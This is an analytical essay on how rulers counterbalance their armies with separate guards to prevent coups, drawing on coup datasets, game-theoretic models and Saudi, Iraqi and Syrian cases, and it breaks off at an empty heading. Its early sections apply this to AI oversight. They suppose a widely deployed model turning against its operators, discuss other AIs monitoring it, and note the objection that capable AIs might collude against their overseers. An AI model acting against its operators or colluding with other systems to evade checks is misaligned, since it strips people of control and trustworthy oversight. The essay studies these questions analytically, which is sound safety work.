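# Counterbalancing security forces against coups, and what it shows about AI systems set to guard one another

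## Coups, counterbalancing and the proposal for AI

Counterbalancing is a strategy for protecting a government against its own army. The ruler sets up one or more armed forces outside the regular military's command, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia, and expects them to block the army if it tries to take power. Political scientists have studied the practice for decades as part of research on preventing coups d'état. More recently, some people concerned with AI safety have hoped for a similar effect when many different AI systems are in use at once: if one turns against the people it is meant to serve, the others might stop it. Governments have long relied on such arrangements, and research on coups documents how well they worked.

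### What counts as a coup

Edward Luttwak gave the best-known account of how a coup works in *Coup d’État: A Practical Handbook*, first published in 1968. In his account, plotters infiltrate a small but crucial part of the state apparatus, then use it to displace the government from control of the rest. They don't need a mass following or a force large enough to win a war, because they use the state's own power. Modern bureaucracies and armies have fixed chains of command and normally carry out orders that come from the right source at the right level, so plotters who seize the right posts can control the rest of the apparatus. Luttwak thought a coup would be very difficult in the most advanced countries, because officials there use their own judgment about which orders are proper.

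Most statistical work on coups now uses the definition in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting chief executive. This excludes revolutions, which the masses carry out, and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. It also excludes a president's seizure of extra powers, because that does not unseat the executive. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts as a coup despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians did the overthrowing. The plotters need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that collapsed when he could not win support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne warn that a definition restricted to soldiers would miss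 failures like this one and make coups look more successful than they are.

By their rule, a coup attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it helps classify unclear cases such as the Soviet attempt of August 1991, which counts as a failure because the plotters sidelined Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Two recent West African cases are easier to classify. Senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló in late November 2025, while in Benin the soldiers who announced a takeover on television on 7 December had lost control to the government a day later, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* reported.

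Powell and Thyne built their dataset by merging 14 earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 candidate events, and then checking the doubtful ones against newspapers and other records. They threw out more than 800. For 171 of these they found no evidence that anything had happened, another 167 involved no overt attempt, and 153 were insurgent fighting. The final dataset has 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe only 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since, but the success rate has not fallen along with the number of attempts. Of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, 12 succeeded.

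Later counts give a similar success rate. *Coups and regimes*, using the same dataset extended to 2023, reports 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate registry at the University of Illinois with its own definitions, lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of a little under 54%. The totals will keep changing. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions to their data were coming.

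The success rate of one half covers only the coups that plotters chose to attempt, and people who face prison or execution if they fail do not usually choose at random. An officer picked at random from an army would have a far worse chance of success. *Coups and regimes* bases its analysis on this point, noting that coups are rare, at about 4% of country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), and that those who launch them have presumably judged the odds to be tolerable.

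### Coup-proofing and its many forms

Rulers know these odds and try to improve them through coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) defines this as the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Rival armed forces are one of several measures Quinlivan identified in three Middle Eastern states. Others include filling sensitive posts with relatives and paying for the whole apparatus.

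The difficulty that makes coup-proofing necessary also makes it awkward. A state needs an army that can defeat rebels and foreign enemies, and an army able to do that is able to carry out a coup. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the research, sorts the responses by what they act on. Some reduce the army's willingness to move against the ruler, chiefly by giving officers money, equipment or political influence. The trouble with these is that a richer army is also a more capable one, and officers who have grown used to the benefits may strike if they expect to lose them. Other measures reduce the army's capability to organize a coup:

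- Purges remove officers whom the ruler distrusts.
- Frequent rotation keeps commanders from building a following among their troops.
- Limits on joint training and on communication between branches make it harder for units to act together.
- Surveillance by intelligence agencies turns up plots before they mature.
- Counterbalancing puts other armed men in the plotters' way.

Sudduth reserves the word coup-proofing for the measures that reduce capability. In Quinlivan's broader usage, payments to the army count as well.

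Unlike the other methods on the list, counterbalancing can leave the army's own officers and organization alone, because it changes the army's surroundings instead. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, wrote the fullest study of the subject, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she explained that a counterbalancing force must meet two requirements. It must answer to the regime through a chain of command separate from the military's, for example through an interior ministry or directly to the president, and it must have access to the centers of power that a coup would target. A border police force stationed far from the capital would meet the first requirement but not the second. An army divided into rival branches under one high command would fail the first, because no branch reports to the ruler independently.

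A single force that meets both conditions is called a counterweight. Luttwak's picture of the state as a machine shows why the separate command matters. Plotters who capture the army's headquarters can send orders down the hierarchy, and most soldiers will probably obey. Those orders have no authority over a presidential guard that has never taken instructions from the army, so the plotters must persuade its commander, fight the guard, or hope it does not intervene.

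Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, created a presidential guard in the early 1960s to offset the regular army, but a coup removed him in 1966. Emily VanMeter, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, notes that De Bruin treats Ghana as a failed attempt at counterbalancing and compares it with more successful efforts in Sierra Leone and Cuba. A presidential guard evidently does not always prevent a coup, and researchers have tried to explain why results vary between countries.

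### The question about AI

The simplest form of the AI question is whether, if one widely deployed AI system turned against its operators, other equally widely deployed systems would stop it.

"Widely deployed" matters because a company that develops a leading AI model runs many copies of it, and customers use them in offices, laboratories, banks and government departments. The copies share the same trained network, so if the model had a hidden disposition to act against its operators, every copy would have it. That would be closer to an army changing sides than to a single soldier deserting. The model would also already be inside the institutions, with access that people had given it for ordinary purposes, a position that Luttwak's plotters have to work for. Systems from other developers would have comparable access but receive their instructions from elsewhere, so on paper they meet De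 Bruin's two conditions for a counterweight.

Some people expect that if one AI system misbehaves, others will intervene. In a 2015 interview quoted by Elektor Magazine, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman compared AIs to people in a society. Most people are good, he said, and their collective strength contains the few who are dangerous. He thought a large number of AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, and that this was much more likely than a world with one AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a more deliberate arrangement, in which people would assign some AI systems to criticize and supervise others. He suggested that the right checks and balances might protect human interests even if no single system were safe on its own.

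Altman's version needs most of the systems to be benign. Karnofsky's does not, which makes it closer to counterbalancing as rulers have practiced it. A ruler who builds a second force usually relies on its members having different interests from the army's, not on their being more virtuous. Both versions also depend on the systems not failing together. That seems plausible if separate companies built them by separate methods, but much less so if they were all trained on the same material.

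Critics reply that sufficiently capable AIs would collude, cooperating against their operators instead of checking one another. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this objection bluntly. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler calls the objection familiar but argues that there may be ways to prevent collusion. No mathematical analysis has settled the question so far. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which calls playing AIs against each other "balance of power", analyzes one AI facing one human side and acknowledges that interactions among several AIs are difficult to formalize.

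### Deterring, defeating and paying for it

Counterbalancing might work in two ways. It might deter officers from attempting a coup, or it might defeat the coups they attempt. Either can happen without the other, so evidence that counterbalancing deters coups is not evidence that it defeats them, or the reverse.

A strategy that makes coups more likely to fail can still leave the ruler no safer if it also provokes more attempts. On the average figures above, there is a coup attempt in about 4% of country-years and half of attempts succeed, so a ruler has about a 2% chance of losing power to a coup in a given year. If a new presidential guard halves the success rate and has no effect on attempts, the yearly risk falls to 1%. If the guard also angers the army so much that attempts double, the risk returns to 2%, and failed attempts rise from the original 2% of years to 6%. The guard's effects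 here are invented for illustration, and the starting averages include stable democracies, where the risk is close to zero.

The data on coups resemble the first half of that example. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts against counterbalanced regimes were less likely to succeed, and in the interview about her later book she said that counterbalancing does not deter soldiers from trying. Failed attempts also do harm. After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged the army and the public service, arrested opponents and shut down media organizations (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

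The same distinction between deterring an attempt and defeating it applies to AI systems. Other systems might deter a disloyal one if it could foresee being stopped and acted on that. If it could not foresee this, or misjudged its chances, the other systems could only try to defeat the attempt once it was under way, and the operators would have to endure it.

Counterbalancing also has drawbacks. Sudduth's review describes a long-standing argument that dividing armed forces against one another makes them worse at fighting wars. De Bruin adds that a new counterweight can breed resentment in the army and provoke the coups it was meant to prevent. De Bruin also says that a coup is more likely to grow into a civil war if it meets armed resistance. A ruler may accept these drawbacks to stay in office, even if the population, which suffers much of the harm, might not.

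### The kinds of evidence

Theorists have modeled the choices of a coup plotter who faces a second armed force. Historians and political scientists have reconstructed individual coups, sometimes from participants' memoirs, to see who resisted and why. Others have compared many countries over many years or studied how divided armies performed in battle. The evidence on AI is newer and consists of arguments, experiments in which models monitor other models, and some experience from actual use.

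The data on coups have weaknesses that no single method removes. Powell and Thyne reasonably leave out plots and rumors, because governments invent them to justify repression, but this also leaves out any plot abandoned for fear of the presidential guard. Researchers can only infer deterrence from how often attempts occur. Rulers who expect a coup are also the most likely to build a guard, so guards and coup attempts may occur together because both result from the same danger. De Bruin observes that many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether counterbalancing kept them there.

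These researchers were explaining the behavior of officers and guardsmen, who have careers and pay to protect and can be shot for choosing the wrong side. None of them designed a coup study with AI in mind. De Bruin is cautious about extending her results even to other political crises. Her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and she has written that she would now say more about how far it applies to other kinds of military intervention in politics.

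## Theory: how a second armed force changes a plotter's choices

### Coups as coordination games

Most officers learn of a coup only once it has begun, and have little time to decide whether to join it, resist it or stay in barracks. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that these decisions determine whether a coup succeeds, and that officers base them mainly on what they expect other officers to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, which Singh defines as a situation where each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so acts on beliefs about what they will do (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

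Singh set this account against two older ones. Luttwak treated a coup as something like a battle, won by the faster, more secretive and more skillful side. Other writers treated it as an election among officers, won by the side most of them agree with. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, sets out Singh's objections to both. Singh objected to the battle view because each side in a coup wants to rule the country, not ruin it in a civil war, so both avoid using their full force, and the losers usually surrender or flee. He objected to the election view because he had interviewed many Ghanaian officers who had fought for or against coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They had considered their own interests and their soldiers' safety, and had backed the side more likely to win.

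Singh's formal model is a version of the battle of the sexes, as Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In this standard game, two players prefer different outcomes, but each would rather give way than end up opposed to the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander who prefers the government gets 2 if he and a fellow commander both support it, 1 if both support the coup, and 0 if they take opposite sides. If he thinks the other will join the coup with probability q, his expected payoff is q from joining and 2(1 − q) from staying loyal, so he joins once q exceeds two-thirds. For a commander who prefers the coup, the 2 and the 1 are reversed, so he joins once q exceeds one-third. A commander's political preference changes his threshold, but both men join if q is 0.8 and neither does if it is 0.2.

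Plotters therefore have to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact" (quoted in Australian Outlook's review). In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he said that plotters usually seize the main television or radio station, shut down the others and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but unit commanders who believe it make it true by lending their support and suppressing any opposition. A broadcast works better than private messages because it creates common knowledge, meaning that each officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.

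Who makes the announcement also matters. Viewers assume that a general who appears on television expects to win. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. Governments can also influence who people expect to win. King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in military uniform in 1981 to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. In Moscow in August 1991 the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that many soldiers were deserting the plotters, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

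The theory probably leaves out too much. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Two older coups fit the theory less well. In Germany in July 1944, the plotters kept telling fellow officers the whole army supported them, but the plot collapsed once it became clear that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed soldiers would not move against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers had sympathizers among the senior generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Rabinowitz adds a case from Singh's own research, in which plotters in Ghana in 1967 controlled the outgoing messages but were still arrested by mid-level officers loyal to the government.

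Exceptions like these matter for counterbalancing. If every armed man joined the side he expected to win, a presidential guard would be one more unit for the plotters to convince, and a good broadcast would win it over along with the rest. A guard can protect the ruler only if plotters find it harder to reach than the army, or if its members have a reason to fight that army officers lack.

### Two ways a counterweight could work

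De Bruin's theory of counterbalancing includes both possibilities. The difficulty of reaching the guard is a coordination obstacle. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, officers in a unified army meet often without arousing suspicion, while the leaders of separate forces rarely meet. A colonel who wants to sound out the commander of the presidential guard may have no innocent reason to visit him. The plotters may have to begin the coup without the guard's agreement and hope that it declares its support later.

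Guards, militias and secret police develop their own organizational interests, and they have an incentive to resist a coup because it threatens those interests. New rulers would have good cause to disband the old guard, since the ousted ruler might use it to stage a rebellion. Plotters can promise to keep the guard intact, but its commander knows that nothing will force them to honor the promise once they hold power, a difficulty game theorists call a commitment problem.

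In the example of the two commanders, joining a successful coup might be worth only 0.2 to the guard's commander, instead of 1, if he expects the new rulers to demote him. He would then join only if he thought the others were more than 91% likely to join, compared with 67% for an army officer with the same politics. A broadcast that persuades the army might well not persuade him. Army officers can foresee this, and if they expect the guard to resist, they will be less sure that the coup will win and less inclined to join it. On Singh's theory, a small guard might even defeat a coup without winning a battle, because visible resistance contradicts the plotters' claim that they have already won.

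Coordination obstacles and incentives to resist would both make coups fail more often, so a lower success rate cannot show which is at work. They differ in other things that a researcher could observe:

| What to observe | If coordination obstacles matter most | If incentives to resist matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Fewer, because plotters give up or someone exposes them | Fewer only if plotters foresee the resistance |
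| The guard during a coup | Surprised, confused or passive | Fights even when the coup seems to be winning |
| The most useful guards | Those with the least contact with army officers | Those with the most to lose under new rulers |
| Violence | Little change | More |

De Bruin concluded from sixteen case studies that incentives to resist a coup matter more than coordination obstacles. But studies of actual attempts may understate those obstacles because they leave out abandoned plots. Counting attempts across many countries only partly solves this problem. If separate forces stop some plots while resentment of those forces inspires others, the total may hardly change.

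### The arithmetic of secrecy

Plotters have good reason to avoid recruiting widely. Suppose, for illustration, that each conspirator has an independent 3% chance of giving the plot away, through carelessness or by informing. The probability that all n conspirators keep the secret is then 0.97ⁿ, so the risk of exposure is about 14% with 5 conspirators and 78% with 50.

This calculation assumes that conspirators leak independently of one another, which is unlikely. Officers from one regiment or family may share reasons for keeping quiet, and a rumor that the police know about the plot may send several to confess at once. When leaks cluster like this, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either everybody talks or nobody does, a plot of 50 has the same 3% chance of leaking as a plot of one.

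In the calculation, every conspirator also has the same 3% chance of talking, although plotters presumably begin with the people they trust most. A plot of ten trusted officers would have a 26% risk of exposure. If five of the ten were instead guardsmen whom the plotters barely knew, each with a 10% chance of talking, the risk would be 49%. Separation between the forces would therefore nearly double the risk of exposure, even with the same number of plotters.

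Plotters can avoid much of this risk by keeping the group small and winning over everyone else after the coup has begun. They then depend heavily on the broadcast, and they have to surprise, bluff or fight a guard that has not agreed to join them.

### The plotter's choice

Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, praised De Bruin's book but would have liked formal notation for the costs, benefits and probabilities involved. A minimal version needs four quantities. Let p be the plotter's chance of success, W the value of winning, L the loss he suffers if he fails, and S the value of staying loyal. He attempts a coup if

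pW − (1 − p)L > S.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose W and L are both 10 and S is 0. If p is 0.45, an attempt is worth 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, which is less than S, so the plotter stays loyal.

The ruler now builds a presidential guard, which cuts p to 0.35 and makes an attempt worth only 3.5 − 6.5 = −3. But the officer also expects the guard to take the army's money and standing, which cuts S to −4. Since −3 is better than −4, he attempts the coup, so the guard has made an attempt more likely even though it lowered the chance of success.

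A guard deters an officer if it lowers the value of attempting a coup more than the value of staying loyal, and provokes him if it does the reverse. With these stakes, cutting p by ten percentage points lowers the value of an attempt by 2, so the guard makes a coup more attractive on balance only if it lowers the value of staying loyal by more than 2. Without the guard, an officer with a 55% chance of success would attempt a coup, because the attempt is worth 1 and loyalty is worth 0. If the guard cut his chances to 45% without harming the army's position, the attempt would be worth −1 and he would stay loyal.

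Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance of success the officer will accept, (L + S)/(W + L), which was 50% before the guard existed and is 30% afterwards. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, a working paper announced in August 2026, proposes that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk. The observed success rate of coups would then reflect the risks and rewards plotters face more than the strength of the regimes they attack. If so, a low success rate under counterbalancing could mean that guards are defeating coups that would otherwise have succeeded, that frightened officers are attempting coups they would once have considered hopeless, or both.

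De Bruin's verbal argument for a falling S is that counterweights breed resentment within the military. She finds a similar motive where peace agreements bring former rebels into the state. According to Hamilton College's summary of that work, sharing power makes existing elites fear a loss of status, and she gives coups in Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999 as examples. Such fears can be mistaken. Sudduth explains that officers in autocracies often know little about the ruler's plans, so they may wrongly conclude that he is breaking his promises to them and attempt a coup.

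A new guard may also raise an officer's estimate of p. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), which studies regimes facing attack from large groups such as protesters, points out that a heavy police presence may embolden citizens by leading them to infer that the leader fears collapse. Army officers could draw the same conclusion from a hurried expansion of the guard. If they came to think the ruler weaker, the extra guardsmen might do little to lower their estimate of p.

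### The motive to strike early

A guard takes time to recruit, arm and train, but officers can see the threat to their position as soon as the ruler announces the guard, so S falls before p does. The officer in the example does best to attempt a coup immediately, which gives him −1, compared with −3 for attempting one later and −4 for doing nothing.

The danger extends to officers who would have tolerated the finished guard. Suppose that it threatens the army only mildly, so that S falls to −2:

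| Situation | Chance of success | Value of attempting | Value of staying loyal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.45 | −1 | 0 | Stay loyal |
| Guard announced but not ready | 0.45 | −1 | −2 | Attempt |
| Guard ready | 0.35 | −3 | −2 | Stay loyal |

This officer attempts a coup only after the ruler decides to build the guard and before it is ready. The theory therefore predicts a cluster of attempts soon after a ruler creates a new force, even where established forces are harmless or helpful to him. De Bruin found higher odds of an attempt in the year after a new force appeared, although rulers who already sense danger are also most likely to create a new force.

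A ruler who fears that the army will retaliate against a new guard can build it quietly or quickly, or wait until the army is in no position to retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to counterbalance despite this risk, and starts from earlier findings that timing is essential. One favorable moment may come after a failed coup. In a model by Little (2017), officers want to join a coup only if others join too, and once a regime has survived a coup, they all know it is relatively strong. They may then stay loyal however dissatisfied they become, because each expects nobody else to rebel. The ruler might then be able to build a guard that would have provoked a coup a year earlier, although in some outcomes of Little's model, coup attempts continue.

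### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and it is the basic problem behind coup-proofing. The traditional conclusion is that greater outside threats raise the risk of a coup, because they compel the ruler to build a stronger army.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this reasoning overlooks what happens after the coup, when the officers who have taken power must deal with the same rebels or foreign enemies. After Mali's army overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012, for example, the country still faced the Tuareg rebellion that had begun before the coup.

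In their model a ruler gives a general an army, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever then holds power must face an outside threat. An army of strength x defeats an opponent of strength y with probability x/(x + y). The ruler's own defenses against a coup have strength 1 and the outside threat has strength T. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the present ruler is worth b, and an attempted coup costs him c whatever happens. He gets nothing if he loses either fight. The two choices are therefore worth:

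- Coup: [x/(x + 1)] × [x/(x + T)] − c
- Loyalty: b × [x/(x + T)]

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25, the general's payoff from loyalty if he survives the outside enemy, and c = 0.30, the cost of attempting a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that the army has strength 4. If the outside threat is small (T = 1), the general has an 80% chance of winning the coup and an 80% chance of surviving the outside enemy. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so he attempts the coup. If the threat is large (T = 4), his chance of surviving the outside enemy falls to 50%. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal. The larger threat makes him less likely to keep power after a coup, while the cost of the coup stays the same.

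The same model can represent a counterweight as stronger defenses around the ruler. If she raises her defenses from 1 to 3 while the outside threat is small, the general's chance of winning the coup falls from 80% to 57%. The coup is then worth about 0.16 to him, less than the 0.20 he gets from loyalty, so the counterweight deters him. But McMahon and Slantchev treat the general's benefit from the existing order as fixed. If the new guard reduced that benefit from 0.25 to 0.15, loyalty would be worth 0.12 and he would attempt the coup, like the officer who fears demotion in the simpler calculation.

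When the ruler knows how serious the outside threat is, no coups occur in the model. She can always give the army slightly less than would make a coup worthwhile, even if this leaves the country poorly defended. McMahon and Slantchev attribute real coups to the army knowing more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who wrongly believes that the threat is large builds an army that knows the threat is small and can risk turning on her. If she wrongly believes that the threat is small, the army stays loyal but may lose to the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most common in long periods of peace, when opinions about possible threats can differ widely, and least common in long wars. Two earlier studies found fewer coups during wars and crises, although there are other explanations, such as officers at the front having fewer opportunities to plot. A visible threat also does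 not guarantee loyalty, since Mali's officers attempted a coup in 2012 while they were fighting a rebellion.

In *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Jack Paine argues that the usual view of outside threats holds only under particular conditions. In that view, as he describes it, a very strong threat compels a ruler to bring rivals into the government even though this puts them in a better position to carry out a coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds that an army can be disloyal without a coup, by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to fight for the old one. In Paine's account, only a radical movement that endangers the whole elite makes a competent army loyal.

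This changes one of the payoffs in McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which the general gets nothing if the outsiders win. Suppose instead that he could stand aside and keep a position worth 0.2 under the new government. Against the large threat, loyalty was worth only 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he would do best to stand aside. The outside threat would then prevent the coup, but the ruler would still fall.

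Paine's argument implies that a ruler has reason to want a guard with poor prospects under anyone else. A professional army may expect any government to need it, but a guard that exists to protect one man cannot count on that. Its dependence on him gives it a reason to resist a coup, and might also keep it fighting an uprising after the army has stood aside.

Trust among the elite may also weaken the dilemma. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that leaders who came to power through a long rebellion can share power credibly with their commanders because they have a history of working together. Such a ruler may have less need of a counterweight. Rulers without that history often rely on a guard, and the guardianship dilemma then applies to the guard as well. In the example with the small outside threat, the ruler needed defenses at least 60% as strong as the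 army to keep the general loyal, and the model assumes that those defenses are loyal to her. A real guard that strong would have a commander inside the palace who could choose whether to stay loyal.

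## Case studies: Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria all built guards strong enough to fight their own armies, and all three regimes were still in power in 1999, when Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, set out to explain why. Plotters had attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and half had succeeded. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power there in November 1970 and still held it. Saddam Hussein had been president of Iraq since 1979 and had survived defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the uprising that followed. Quinlivan described how the three regimes protected themselves, and took their survival as evidence that the protection worked.

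### Five elements of coup-proofing

Quinlivan found the same five elements in each country:

- Rulers filled the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to them by family, tribe or religion, while giving other groups a share in the wider regime.
- They built a parallel military.
- They set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported separately to the top.
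- They trained the regular army's officers well in the technical side of war.
- They found the money to pay for all this.

Recruiting from a loyal community limits how large a trustworthy force can be. The Alawites, the Assads' religious minority, made up about 12% of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, they would provide 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000, but a government fighting serious internal unrest may need 20, as in Northern Ireland. An army needs far more men. Even if every man of that age serves, a community must number over 70,000 to supply the 10,000 or so junior soldiers of one division. Saddam's tribe, at about 0.1% of Iraqis, was much too small to do this.

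A ruler who wants a large army has to recruit from groups he distrusts. In Quinlivan's account, a parallel military drawn from trusted groups lets him take that risk.

### The parallel military

Quinlivan's parallel military meets De Bruin's two conditions for a counterweight, because it is stationed near the places plotters must seize and answers to the ruler outside the defense ministry's chain of command. It need not be as large as the army or able to beat it in a civil war, but it must be loyal and strong enough to fight any disloyal units near those places. Quinlivan also thought that it should have the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that officers considering a coup would take it into account, and that its soldiers must believe they could face the army.

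Iraq had tried a party militia as a cheaper substitute. The Baath Party, an Arab nationalist party that ruled both Iraq and Syria, relied on the militia during its first period of rule in Baghdad, but it failed to keep the party in power. A later version, the Popular Army, grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the war with Iran in the 1980s. It had little training and few heavy weapons, and it often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

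Quinlivan's figures for 1998 show that the parallel forces in Iraq and Syria were much smaller than the armies they faced:

| Country | Regular ground forces | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3 armored, 5 mechanized and 1 airborne brigades | National Guard: 3 mechanized and 5 infantry brigades; Royal Guard: 1 regiment |
| Iraq | 3 armored, 3 mechanized and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armored, 3 mechanized and 1 infantry divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; Special Forces: 2 brigades |
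| Syria | 6 armored and 3 mechanized divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; Special Forces: 1 division |

The Saudi National Guard is older than the Saudi army. It grew out of tribes from the Nejd, in central Arabia, that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929, and it still recruits from them. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, a western region that Ibn Saud conquered. In the 1970s the government moved the army to new bases near the borders and stationed most of the larger guard units in Riyadh, Jeddah and Ha'il, so an army column marching on Riyadh would have to get past the guard. The state also pays subsidies to the tribes through the guard, which gives the tribes a financial reason to defend the royal family.

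Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small force in Baghdad, which Saddam filled with party members and men from his home town of Tikrit. It had only about one brigade when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and seven by 1986. In March 1987, Saddam and his commanders discussed the possibility of losing the war, and the regime then expanded the guard to 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply so many men, so the guard took competent officers from the army and drafted college students. It became Iraq's main attacking force and grew less distinct from the army. After the Gulf War, Saddam faced the guardianship dilemma again, and he picked reliable men from the surviving guard units to form the Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

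In Syria, Assad created the Defense Companies to protect airfields and government buildings around Damascus, and put his younger brother Rifaat in command. By 1982 they had four brigades and priority in receiving the newest tanks. Assad also relied on the Special Forces, commandos under his old friend Ali Haydar that grew into a second parallel military, and on a separate Republican Guard. He kept one regular unit, the 3rd Armored Division, close to the capital under a commander with personal ties to him.

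### Security agencies that watched one another

A ruler can survive an army that does nothing, but his survival depends on his security services finding plots. Quinlivan compared overlapping agencies to a market in which several sellers offer security to one buyer. An agency that ignores a plot risks a rival reporting it first. In Syria, three of the main agencies (General Intelligence, Military Intelligence and Air Force Intelligence) could all work on internal security. Assad usually telephoned his subordinates rather than taking their calls, but three or four security chiefs were allowed to call him, so no single chief controlled what he heard.

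In June 1973, a plot by Nazim Kzar, the regime's only security chief, showed the danger of Iraq's reliance on one agency. Kzar invited the defense and interior ministers to the opening of a "research center" near Baghdad and locked them up when they arrived. Time's *Iraq* reports that officials waiting at the airport for President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr to return from Eastern Europe raised the alarm when the ministers failed to appear. Kzar fled toward Iran with his hostages and 15 accomplices. Troops in helicopters caught him three miles from the border, but he had already killed the defense minister. The regime executed Kzar and 21 others.

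Accounts of Kzar's aims differ. Country Studies, a reference series, reports that he planned to kill both Bakr and Saddam, and that he resented the dominance of Sunnis and Tikritis in the party. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nadhim Kzar*, he meant to kill Bakr at the airport but called it off because the plane was late. In a recorded meeting summarized by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Saddam told colleagues that Kzar had confessed to planning to kill him there, though a confession made to that regime's interrogators is weak evidence.

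Quinlivan concluded that Kzar's position as sole security chief almost made up for his plot's poor organization and lack of political support. Iraq's security agencies multiplied afterwards. One of them, the Military Security Service, was independent of the rest and had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. The case is good evidence that a lone security chief is dangerous, but weaker evidence that a second agency would have caught Kzar, because the absence of two ministers from an airport reception exposed him.

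### Why skilled officers might be easier to deter

Kzar's plot was careless. Quinlivan argued that more professional plotters would be easier to deter, even though training should also make officers better at coups. He reasoned that skilled officers know how much force an operation needs and plan for the worst case. If a parallel force stands in the way, they will assume they may have to defeat it and will want considerably more strength than it has. They will then have to bring more units into the plot, which creates more messages between commanders and more written plans for the security agencies to find. They may also never feel ready by the standards of a proper military operation.

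Suppose a coup needs two brigades if there is no guard. If the guard has four brigades and the plotters want twice its strength, they need eight. At the 3% risk of exposure per conspirator used earlier, recruiting the brigade commanders alone carries a 6% risk of exposure with two brigades and a 22% risk with eight.

Quinlivan's argument assumes that officers think of a coup as a battle. If Singh is right that plotters win by convincing other officers that they have already won, a skilled officer who understood this would not wait for eight brigades. Quinlivan gives no example of trained officers abandoning a plot for the reasons he describes. Rank may matter as well as skill. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), who studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa, argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so the best way to prevent a coup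 depends on which group is plotting it.

### The Damascus standoff of 1984

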